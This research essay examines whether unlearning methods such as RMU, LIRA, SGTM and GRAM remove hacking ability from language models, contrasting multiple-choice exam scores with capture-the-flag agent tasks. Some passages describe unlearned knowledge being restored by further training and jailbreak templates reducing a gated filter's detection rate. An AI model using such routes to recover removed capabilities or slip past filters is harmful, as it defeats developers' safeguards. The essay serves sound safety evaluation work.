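# Testing unlearned AI models on capture-the-flag and exploitation tasks

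## What unlearning changes, and how cyber ability is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses specified knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. Much of the early work aimed to protect privacy. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a model may already have trained on that data when the request arrives. More recently, researchers have applied the same idea to dangerous knowledge. Large language models learn from internet text, some of which explains how to break into computers, and a developer might try to remove that knowledge before releasing the model to the public.

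Researchers usually check the result of unlearning with a multiple-choice exam. But a language model with access to a command line can also work as an agent, which means it runs programs, reads their output and tries again. The exam doesn't test whether a model that no longer answers questions about hacking can still hack.

### Removing data and removing an ability

Part of the difficulty is that "unlearning" refers to two different goals. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by the model each should produce. Let $D$ be the training data, $A(D)$ the original model trained on it, and $S$ the forget set, which is the text whose content should be removed. They use "untraining" for procedures that aim to produce $A(D \setminus S)$, the model that training from scratch without $S$ would have produced. They reserve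 "unlearning" for procedures that aim to produce $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ is every training example that conveys the unwanted concept or behaviour and $S$ is only a sample of it.

Suppose $S$ holds five hundred articles about one kind of software flaw, and the training data holds fifty thousand more on it. Perfect untraining would leave the model about as well informed as before, since the other articles cover the same material. It could even answer questions about the five hundred deleted articles. A developer worried about hacking wants to remove the model's knowledge of the flaw, whichever articles it came from.

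It is unclear what $S^{\text{full}}$ would be for hacking. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to concepts that correspond to a well-defined part of the training data. They give edge detection in images as an ability that may have no such part, because many different examples contribute to it. Facts about a particular attack tool seem to come from an identifiable body of text. Writing a working script or interpreting an error message seems much more like edge detection, with no obvious set of documents to delete.

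*Position* (2026), a paper on overuse of the term, applies the retraining standard strictly. If the forget set helped to produce a useful ability, a properly unlearned model must lose that ability too, and a method designed to keep it counts as suppression or editing. Common usage is looser. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) asks for both erasing the target's influence and removing the capabilities that go with it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), describes the aim as removing the target's influence while preserving other capabilities. In practice, nobody retrains a large language model to obtain the reference for comparison. Researchers often don't control the training data either, and Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the forget set may never have been part of it.

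### Representation misdirection for unlearning

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the best-known method for unlearning hazardous knowledge. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations on hazardous text and normal ones on everything else.

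1. Make two copies of the original model and freeze one of them. Pick a fairly early layer $\ell$ (layer 7 in the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B, layer 15 in the larger Yi-34B).
2. Draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and keep it fixed from then on.
3. Feed the unfrozen copy text from the forget set, and penalise it for every bit of distance between its activations at layer $\ell$ and a scaled-up version of $\mathbf{u}$.
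4. Feed both copies text from the retain set, the text on which the model should stay unchanged, and penalise the unfrozen copy for any difference from the frozen one.
5. Adjust the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ to shrink the total penalty, and repeat for a few hundred batches.

The total penalty, or loss, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

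Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$ and $L_f$ is its length in tokens; $x_r$, $D_{\text{retain}}$ and $L_r$ are the same for the retain set. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ are the activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, in the copy under training and in the frozen copy. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1, with entries drawn at random between 0 and 1. The double bars with the small 2s give squared distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over passages. The developer chooses $c$, which sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become (6.5 for Zephyr-7B, 300 for Yi-34B), and $\alpha$, which sets how heavily changes on ordinary text count (1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B).

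The direction $\mathbf{u}$ carries no meaning. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those a novice might have, until Li and colleagues found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, which makes them harder for later layers to process.

The loss concerns activations on text that resembles the forget set, not hacking as an activity, so much depends on what that text was. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for passages on offensive topics, had a language model rate each one for detailed offensive content, and kept those that scored at least 9 out of 10. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered passages on operating systems, databases and web development, but left them out because RMU worked better when the two sets clearly differed in content. As a result, no term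 in the loss specifically protects ordinary programming text.

An agent working on a computer constantly encounters this in-between material, such as source code, directory listings and error messages. The paper gives little evidence of what an RMU model writes when it has to produce more than a single letter. Li and colleagues asked the unlearned Yi-34B a free-form cyber question, attaching a string of characters they had optimised to force an answer, and got back stray letters and punctuation. The attached string may have contributed to that. Still, a model that broke down this way halfway through a task would fail any hacking test, and the failure would be weak evidence that it had lost the ability to hack.

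Cybersecurity is also a difficult subject for the method. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), which counts RMU among the standard techniques, says that hazardous and harmless tasks use the same vocabulary and reasoning pathways, so a change aimed at one affects the other. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) likewise names cybersecurity as a field where such dual-use knowledge limits what unlearning can do. Li and colleagues had already written that most security knowledge serves both attackers and defenders, and they expected their biology questions to be the more useful ones for reducing risk through unlearning.

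### How WMDP-Cyber works

Models unlearned with RMU are usually tested on WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which was introduced in the same paper as RMU. It has 1,987 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues arranged the questions by the stages of an attack. The largest group, 1,242 questions, covers finding weaknesses and preparing to use them, and includes reading assembly code, reviewing functions and dissecting network packets. Some questions therefore require working something out from a snippet, though the answer is always one of the four options. Another 272 questions cover exploitation, 271 background knowledge, 182 what an attacker does after getting in, and 20 reconnaissance. The exploitation and post-exploitation questions cover widely used attack frameworks.

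The prompt gives the question and the options and ends at the word "Answer". Software then compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scoring method and explains that a model trained to refuse may still hold the knowledge, which comparing the four letters detects even when the written reply would have been a refusal.

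Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and compared them before and after. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. All scores are percentages.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, college computer science | MMLU, computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
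| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

These results are from 2024, on models that were modest even then, and they matter now mainly because so much later work copies the set-up. They were a clear advance at the time. On Zephyr-7B, the best of three older methods lowered the WMDP-Cyber score only to 35.0, and it also lowered MMLU to 40.7. The RMU scores are close to guessing, though not quite at it (on this many questions, pure guessing would score between about 23% and 27% 95% of the time). But Yi-34B also lost 38 points on MMLU's computer security questions (last column), which cover an ordinary academic subject. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the method removes too much.

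The evidence is mixed on whether unlearning removes knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict answers from the unlearned models' activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. But further training on the cyber forget set restored the WMDP-Cyber score, and the researchers acknowledged that RMU, which alters only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

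WMDP suits the threat its makers had in mind, in which a person gets expertise from a chatbot and then carries out the attack. It is less suited to agents, where the model carries out the steps itself. Li and colleagues warned that four-choice questions might miss hazards that appear only in larger end-to-end tests, and that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Researchers still rely on it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a new method that beats RMU on Zephyr-7B and the even smaller Phi-1.5B, again measured by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

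### One hacking task from start to finish

The most common way to test an agent's hacking ability is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security puzzle in a contained environment. The agent has to exploit a weakness to recover a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a collection of such tasks, describes precisely how they work.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs an agent scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue over many steps. At step $t$ the model takes everything in its memory so far, $m_t$, and writes a response $r_t$ containing one action $a_t$, usually a command. The scaffold runs that command on the computer, whose state changes from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, and collects the output $o_t$. It then adds the response and the output to the memory:

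$$r_t, a_t = \text{Act}(m_t), \qquad s_t, o_t = \text{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = \text{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

The loop runs until the agent submits its one allowed answer or reaches a step limit. A program checks the answer against the real flag and scores it 1 or 0.

Zhang and colleagues use a task called MOTP as their example. The target is a small website whose login page asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the site's source files, and the live site runs on a separate server.

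The model first explores by listing the files, opening them and working out how the login page fits together. This takes some recall of standard commands and of how websites are usually laid out, but no knowledge specific to hacking. Mostly the model has to plan what to read first and what to ignore.

Next the agent has to find MOTP's two weaknesses. One file contains the username and password, so careful reading is enough to find the first. The second is a mistake in how the program checks the one-time codes. Recalling security knowledge matters most here, because anyone who has seen this kind of mistake will recognise it quickly. An agent without that knowledge would have to work out the mistake from how the programming language behaves, or experiment.

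The agent exploits the weaknesses by combining them in a request to the live server. This requires coding and a little recall of formats. It also requires error recovery, because when an attempt fails, the agent must read the server's reply, guess what went wrong and change something.

The agent has to recover a flag that only the server holds, but the local files contain a dummy flag. It gets a single submission, so it has to keep track of which flag is real before submitting.

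This division of labour is an interpretation of the task, not a measurement, but one run in *Cybench* fits it. Zhang and colleagues split MOTP into five sequential questions, the last of which asks for the flag, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model named the wrong file when asked where the one-time-code mistake was, but the next question happened to mention the right one, and the model went on to capture the flag.

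### Knowing, being able, succeeding

Several studies have found that security knowledge alone gives agents limited practical ability. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), models score 70–89% on knowledge exams but do less well on practical tasks. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) tested models on 1,996 CTF knowledge points. On open-ended questions, the models were poor at matching what they knew to a concrete scenario, especially a hard one. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck is applying knowledge rather than storing it.

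These results show that knowledge is not sufficient, but a developer who removes knowledge assumes that it is necessary, and the evidence for that is thinner and mixed. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reanalysed 180 runs of a CTF agent with and without written notes on procedure. The notes raised success by 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to +24.6, so the true effect could be zero or large. The paper suggests that the notes add little because the environment's responses already give the agent so much information. If so, an agent might make up for much of the procedure it is missing by trial and error. But the experiment gave notes to a model that may already have contained the same material, which doesn't test what happens when that material is removed.

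*SoK* (2025), a review of research on security agents, includes a much starker result. In one study, an agent's success at exploiting known flaws rose from 7% to 87% when the researchers supplied the public description of the flaw. Information can evidently be decisive, but an unlearned model could still get it from the prompt, because unlearning is supposed to leave the model able to read.

Workforce planners in cybersecurity have long distinguished between knowledge, skills and tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a framework for describing security jobs that defines knowledge as "a retrievable set of concepts within memory" and a task as an activity directed at an organisation's objectives. The State of Tennessee's *Workforce Framework*, which summarises the NIST framework, defines skill as "the capacity to perform an observable action". For a model, knowledge is being able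 to pick out or state what a certain kind of flaw is, skill is being able to write code that exploits it, and success at a task is getting the flag on a particular machine, with a particular scaffold, before the steps run out.

WMDP-Cyber mostly measures knowledge and a CTF score measures success, so skill has to be inferred. Success is stronger evidence of skill than failure is of its absence. An agent that captures the flag by breaking in had enough skill for that task, whatever it knew beforehand. An agent that fails may lack the skill, or it may have run out of steps, been hindered by a poorly designed scaffold, or suffered general damage from the unlearning.

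## What studies of cyber unlearning have measured so far

The most direct way to test whether unlearning removes hacking skill would be to give the same CTF task to an unlearned model and the original model and compare the results. As of October 2026, searches found no published study that did this or that ran an unlearned model on any exploitation task. The searches may have missed a study that uses different wording, and a company could have run the test without publishing it.

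Researchers have mostly published exam scores. In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote a much larger cyber exam and sorted its questions by attack technique. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) used WMDP-Cyber to test a new method (LIRA) and checked how many of the exam's questions are dangerous at all. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) lowered the WMDP-Cyber score without changing the model's weights.

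In two other papers, researchers planned for the removal before training started and judged it mainly by how well the model predicted text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed Spanish from one model and biology from another. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, made cybersecurity one of the removable subjects.

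| Paper | Model and size | Removal method | Cyber measure | Hands-on hacking task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B, Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | WMDP-Cyber | None |
| Lang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Eight methods, RMU among them | About 34,000 questions sorted by attack technique | None |
| Easley and Farquhar | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | LIRA, which hides the topic of a question from later layers | WMDP-Cyber, and prediction loss on written answers | None |
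| Turani and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Redirecting activations while the model runs | WMDP-Cyber | None in the main experiments |
| Shilov and colleagues | 64M and 254M parameters | Confining a subject to a few parameters during training, then deleting them | None (Spanish and biology) | Not applicable |
| Roland and colleagues | 50M to 5B parameters | Training a removable module for each subject | Prediction loss on security papers | None |

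In their July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues use "cyber defence" to mean using unlearning to stop people extracting things from a model, including private data and copyrighted text. Knowledge of cyberattacks is only one item in their category of hazardous knowledge. They separate three depths of removal: the model stops expressing the knowledge, its internal representation of the knowledge weakens, or it becomes equivalent to a model trained without the material. They hold that hazardous knowledge needs the third, and that no method they reviewed achieves it. They also think WMDP and similar benchmarks measure whether a model has stopped expressing something but can't certify that the knowledge is gone.

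That criticism is about whether someone could restore the knowledge, not whether a lower exam score means fewer successful break-ins.

### Sorting the questions by attack technique

A falling WMDP-Cyber score could mean that a model has lost a little knowledge of every topic, or that it has lost some topics completely and kept others. Lang and colleagues built the UNCD evaluation to tell these cases apart. Its topics come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques grouped by purpose, such as reconnaissance or evading defences. GPT-4o wrote the questions and seven computer science doctoral students checked them. About 26,000 easy questions test one technique each, and 8,000 harder ones describe scenarios that involve an average of 2.1 techniques. Another 2,000 questions cover ordinary computer science, which the model should still know after unlearning.

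To turn the answers into a profile, they borrowed a tool from educational testing called cognitive diagnosis. Each version of a model, including versions saved partway through unlearning, counts as a student. The diagnosis fits an equation to all the students' answers:

$$\hat{y}_{ij} = \sigma\big(f((\theta_i - \beta_j) \odot Q_j)\big)$$

$\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the predicted chance that student $i$ answers question $j$ correctly. The list $\theta_i$ holds the student's mastery of each concept, and its fitted values are the student's profile. $\beta_j$ holds the question's difficulty on each concept. $Q_j$ is a row of ones and zeros marking the concepts that the question tests, so multiplying by it (the symbol $\odot$) removes the other concepts. $f$ rises with mastery, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

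The methods differed in how evenly they removed knowledge across topics. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers combined gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, with ordinary training on the retain set. This removed more knowledge of command-and-control (how attackers direct machines they have taken over) than of other topics. Negative preference optimization, a modified form of gradient ascent that damages the model less, reduced knowledge of all the topics at about the same rate. Lang and colleagues also show two methods that lowered accuracy by similar amounts but still left knowledge of reconnaissance and of evading defences. An agent that has forgotten one stage of an attack but not the others might be stopped completely or hardly at all, depending on the task.

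The average of a profile adds little to plain accuracy, since the two had a correlation of 0.93. UNCD improves on WMDP-Cyber through the breakdown within each profile. However, even its scenario questions require only an answer, and nothing runs on a computer. Despite its name, the paper's "UNCD-Agent" is a procedure for finding topics the model still knows and generating more text to unlearn them, not a hands-on test.

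### How low the score should go

Papers that use WMDP-Cyber usually treat 25%, the score expected from guessing, as the target. Easley and Farquhar argue that this is the wrong target, and their own method leaves the model scoring well above it.

LIRA changes how a model represents a question before it starts to answer. The researchers train a classifier to predict, from activations two-thirds of the way through the network, whether a question belongs to the unwanted subject. They then adjust the model's middle layers until the classifier can no longer do so, retrain the classifier, and repeat. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 58% to 37%.

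They also had people rate a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions, and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous. One of the 20 asked which command changes a file's permissions, and another asked which program compresses files. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should guess on the other 108 and do as well as before on these 20. Taking "as well as before" to be the original 58%, the ideal score is

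$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} = \frac{27 + 11.6}{128} \approx 0.30$$

Easley and Farquhar call this conservative, since the harmless questions tend to be basic, and a model gets them right more often than the others. If the model answered all 20 correctly, the sum would be $(27 + 20)/128 \approx 0.37$, which is the score LIRA reached.

That match suits the researchers, who themselves decided which questions were dangerous and which were harmless. The sample is also small. Finding 20 harmless questions in 128 is compatible with a true share of about 10% to 23%, which would put the ideal score between 28% and 33%. Even so, some of the exam covers things that any computer user might know, and a model that drops to 25% has lost that knowledge too.

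The same calculation gives an ideal score of about 28.0% for Zephyr-7B, which started at 44.0%. Li and colleagues measured 28.2% after RMU. For Yi-34B, the ideal score is 28.9% and they measured 29.0%. Perfectly selective removal would produce about the same scores, so they need not mean that a little hazardous knowledge remained. They also don't prove that the removal was selective, because the total doesn't show which questions the model still gets right. Yi-34B's 38-point fall on MMLU's computer security questions suggests that RMU removed much of the harmless knowledge too.

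Turani and colleagues report the lowest score in the group. Their method reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The ideal WMDP-Cyber score for that starting point is about 27.8%. On 1,987 questions, a difference this small could be due to chance, but any further fall would be a bad sign.

Their method also shows that an exam might predict little about an agent. They sort the forget set into clusters of related text and record each cluster's average activations at one layer. A small separate model compares each prompt with the clusters. If the prompt is close enough to one, the software rotates the main model's activations away from that cluster's direction. Otherwise the main model runs unchanged. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the hazardous content stays in the weights, and they intend the method for companies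 that keep their weights private.

The result then depends on whether the comparison flags the prompt. An exam question about an attack tool closely resembles the forget set. During a CTF task, the model sees file listings, source code and server replies, many of which could come from any programming job. In a separate test on facts about fictional authors, Turani and colleagues wrapped the forbidden questions in seven standard jailbreak templates, and the share that the comparison caught fell from 86% to 74%. Their main experiments don't show what it would catch over thirty steps of a hacking task.

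Multiple-choice exams can miss damage to a model as well as ability it still has, because they don't test whether it writes coherently. The models that Easley and Farquhar unlearned with RMU often wrote nonsense, such as "of the 'of' be the 'of' nature of the 'of' is", as Yi-34B did in the earlier test.

### Keeping the knowledge separable from the start

A developer can filter hazardous text out of the training data instead of removing the knowledge afterwards, but that text is hard to identify. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that can be set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents. At that setting, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, so filtering with it discards more than 8% of the training data. Their alternative, selective gradient masking (SGTM), is meant to tolerate classification mistakes.

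SGTM reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, about 3% of the units in each layer in Shilov and colleagues' first experiment. Only the reserved part learns from training passages labelled "unwanted". When a passage is clearly about something else, the software switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Passages with no clear label train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled unwanted passages still mostly changed the reserved part, which by then had specialised in the subject. This is why labelling errors do less harm than under filtering.

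They tried this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They judged removal by prediction loss. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over the passage. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39, so a higher loss means worse prediction.

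For any given loss on other subjects, SGTM left the Wikipedia model with a higher loss on biology than filtering did, but it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge. When some Spanish stories were unlabelled, filtering quickly lost its effect, while SGTM lost it more slowly. That slower decline could be valuable in cybersecurity, where an ordinary code repository may contain a few hazardous lines. But Shilov and colleagues didn't test SGTM on cybersecurity, and predicting encyclopaedia articles about biology badly is very different from being unable to carry out a task.

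### A removable cybersecurity module

Roland and colleagues develop the same idea into a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), and they do include cybersecurity. They aim to control access, so that a developer could train one model and switch on its cyber module only for a trusted security company.

Each layer of a GRAM model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

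$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the activations entering and leaving, $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 for on or 0 for off. The core is always on. During training, the core and the cyber module both process each batch of security text. The batch always updates the cyber module, and in the main experiments it updates the core half the time. On one in five batches of general text, a randomly chosen module is also switched on, which helps the core work equally well with or without it. Removing the ability means setting the cyber module's $m_i$ to 0.

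A raw loss is hard to interpret, because a gap of 0.2 may be trivial on one subject and large on another. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into what they call a compute ratio. They train a baseline model of the same size on everything and record its loss on each subject as training goes on. To those points they fit a curve $L(s)$ that gives the loss after $s$ training steps. Running the curve backwards turns any loss into a number of steps, and for a model $M$ the ratio is

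$$\text{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of } M)}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the baseline})}$$

As an invented example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on security papers follows $L(s) = 10\,s^{-0.15}$, finishing at 2.51. With the cyber module switched off, the GRAM model has a loss of 2.71 on the same papers, which the baseline reached at about step 6,000. The compute ratio is therefore 6,000/10,000, or 0.6.

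In the example, the loss rose by 0.2, so the typical probability given to the correct next token fell from about 8.1% to 6.7%. This small change lowers the ratio to 0.6 because the last stretch of training improves prediction only slightly. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model has 60% of the hacking ability. The calculation doesn't show whether a model 60% of the way through training could capture a flag that the finished baseline could.

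Roland and colleagues find that GRAM works nearly as well as training separate models on filtered data. On children's stories, the average ratio on removed topics (lower is better) was 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering. GRAM did much better than filtering in a 400-million-parameter experiment where half the training text had no label, averaging 0.60 against 0.85. Even filtering with perfect labels doesn't bring the ratio near zero, because a model learns a lot about the wording of any subject from general text. The ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes were each run only once. Roland and colleagues suggest the ratio fell because more of a large model's improvement on a subject comes from knowledge specific to that subject.

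These averages combine cybersecurity with virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, depending on which subject stays on. The paper plots cybersecurity separately but gives no number for it. Its fourteen appendices contain no task-based cyber test either. They cover training settings, further loss comparisons, sample continuations of children's stories, and sentences with the badly predicted words highlighted. The cybersecurity sentence defines the success rate of attacks that trick a machine learning model into misclassifying inputs, not attacks that break into computers.

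Roland and colleagues trained the cyber module on about 40 million tokens of academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. They trained the core on educational web pages and 2.4 billion tokens of code. They labeled the data by source, so a web page about hacking or a script that exploits a flaw would have gone into the core's training data. Switching the module off removes some of the knowledge in security papers, but an agent working through a CTF task might depend more on what the core learned from code.

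Roland and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that prediction loss is a strong predictor of performance on practical tasks, though they concede that it "may not give a complete picture". Their argument is reasonable for comparing ordinary models, but it is less clear that it holds for a model that has unlearned one subject, whose loss rises on particular technical words and hardly at all elsewhere.

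### Why the hands-on test is missing

Researchers seldom explain an experiment they didn't run, so the reasons have to come from how they work.

The models are probably too weak for capture-the-flag tasks. Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model can read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, perhaps two pages, so an agent's record of commands and replies would soon exceed the limit. The model also hasn't been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers don't know whether such training would preserve the separation between core and modules. Prediction loss may be the only informative measure for models like this.

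Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters can at least attempt a task, but if the original model nearly always fails, it has little ability for unlearning to remove. Suppose the original solves 2 of 40 tasks and the unlearned model solves none. Even if unlearning had no effect, both successes would come from the original about a quarter of the time. This is only a partial explanation, because Li and colleagues unlearned a 34-billion-parameter model in 2024, and applying RMU to a stronger open model would not take much work.

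The computing and labor a test requires matter most while researchers are still developing a method, because they have many versions to test. Lang and colleagues compared eight methods on two models at four points during unlearning, or 64 versions in all. An exam question takes one short pass through the model, whereas a CTF attempt takes a pass for every token of every command, over a growing record, and needs an isolated computer that someone has to reset before the next attempt. Running CTF tasks on all 64 versions would be impractical. But researchers could develop a method with exams and run hacking tasks only on the original and final versions, so these demands don't explain the complete absence of such tests.

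The lack of CTF comparisons may owe more to researchers' habit of comparing their results with published numbers. Turani and colleagues tested their method on newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 from 2026, when unlearning information about fictional authors. For cybersecurity, they returned to Zephyr-7B, the model on which Li and colleagues had introduced RMU two years earlier, where they could compare their 26.5% with RMU's 28.2%. The first researchers to run a CTF comparison will have no earlier result to beat and will have to persuade reviewers that their choice of tasks, scaffold and number of attempts was fair.

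## Which models to compare with an unlearned one

A model can fail most CTF tasks while still holding the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with no reported unlearning, solved 7 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, with ten attempts at each. It scored 70.5% on WMDP-Cyber. If an unlearned model also solved 7, its developer could not conclude from that result alone that the unlearning had worked.

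An evaluator can interpret an unlearned model's low score only by comparing it with the score of a matched baseline, a second model that differs from the unlearned one in one known way. Both models must have the same tasks, scaffold, prompts, time limit and number of attempts. If their scores differ, the known difference between the models is the likely reason. The right baseline depends on which explanation of the score the evaluator wants to rule out.

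### Why the score might fall, and why it might not

The developer hopes that the model fails because it no longer has knowledge the tasks need. In that case, it should have a low WMDP-Cyber score and fail more hacking tasks, but still manage harmless work such as fixing a bug, configuring a web server or searching log files. Its failures should be concentrated in tasks that depend on the lost knowledge, and a hint that supplies the missing fact should let it solve some of them.

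Unlearning may instead have damaged the model's general ability to write code or keep track of a long task. In that case, its scores fall on harmless terminal and coding tasks as well as on hacking tasks. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) reports an extreme case. Applying RMU to Llama-3-8B lowered its WMDP-Cyber score from 44% to 27%, as intended, but also lowered its MMLU score from 60% to 23%, which is no better than guessing. A model in that state would probably fail almost any task.

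Li and colleagues found less obvious damage when they used an older method called SCRUB on Zephyr-7B. The model's score on college computer science only fell from 50% to 49%, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates written answers out of 10, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. An agent has to write every command it runs, so an evaluator should test its harmless abilities on harmless tasks in the same scaffold as the hacking tasks.

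Some damage affects only harmless knowledge close to the forget set. Diamant and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 100 safe cybersecurity questions, which a human expert checked. RMU left Zephyr-7B's MMLU score nearly unchanged (58.7% to 57.6%), but the model's score on these questions fell from 96% to 46%. The questions were probably easy, since a 7-billion-parameter model started at 96%, but a 50-point fall is far too large to be chance.

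The harmless tasks should therefore include some that are close to security. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares how much unlearning changes a model on the forget set, on harmless text from the same field, and on unrelated text such as Wikipedia. Well-targeted unlearning changes the model much more on the forget set than on either kind of harmless text. The equivalents for agents would be hacking tasks, system administration and general programming.

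A third possibility is that the model refuses or produces nonsense. *AGT^AO* (2026), which presents a new unlearning method, shows Zephyr-7B's answers to a question about Windows passwords after unlearning with several older methods. The model wrote disconnected keywords after gradient ascent, while after negative preference optimization it declined to answer and then revealed the reasoning in brackets. Ordinary models do something similar in CTF tasks. Meta describes "soft refusals" by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which sometimes gave general advice on solving a task but took none of the steps.

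A model that refuses may still rank the right letter first on WMDP-Cyber, because the scoring ignores the written reply. Its exam score can stay high while its hacking score collapses. A model that breaks down on security text is likely to do badly on both, and if it can still do ordinary programming, its scores look like those of a model that has lost the knowledge. Easley and Farquhar ended an unlearning run if the model's prediction loss on retain text rose above 3, roughly the point where its output turned to nonsense. That precaution wouldn't catch a model that writes well about everyday subjects but produces nonsense when given exploit code. An evaluator has to read the transcripts, and may need further elicitation to tell refusal from inability.

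Finally, the hacking score might not fall. The model could have lost many facts about attacks and still work out what to do from the source code, the documentation on the machine and the error messages, though it might take more steps than before.

A steady score could also mean that the tasks required little hacking. Milner, Shao and colleagues examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 CTF tasks in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). They found evidence of a real exploit for only 62–87% of the recovered flags, depending on the collection of tasks. In many other cases, the agent found the flag on the target without a demonstrated attack, and unlearning would have little effect on its ability to read the flag.

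Memory can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, since an unlearned model might fail a task only because it forgot the published answer. Simple recall of flags seems rare. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, Milner and colleagues judged that the model had worked out 115 and remembered 9. But a model could also remember a published solution and carry it out, which would leave the same evidence as an exploit it devised itself.

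These explanations predict different patterns:

| What happened | WMDP-Cyber | Hacking tasks | Harmless terminal and coding tasks | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost needed knowledge | Falls | Fall, mostly where the lost facts matter | Little change | Sensible attempts that miss the weakness |
| General ability suffered | Usually falls | Fall broadly | Fall too | Faulty commands, forgotten results |
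| The model refuses | May hold up | Fall | Little change, unless they resemble security work | Refusals, or advice in place of commands |
| The model breaks down on security text | Falls | Fall | Little change, unless they resemble security work | Nonsense that starts partway through |
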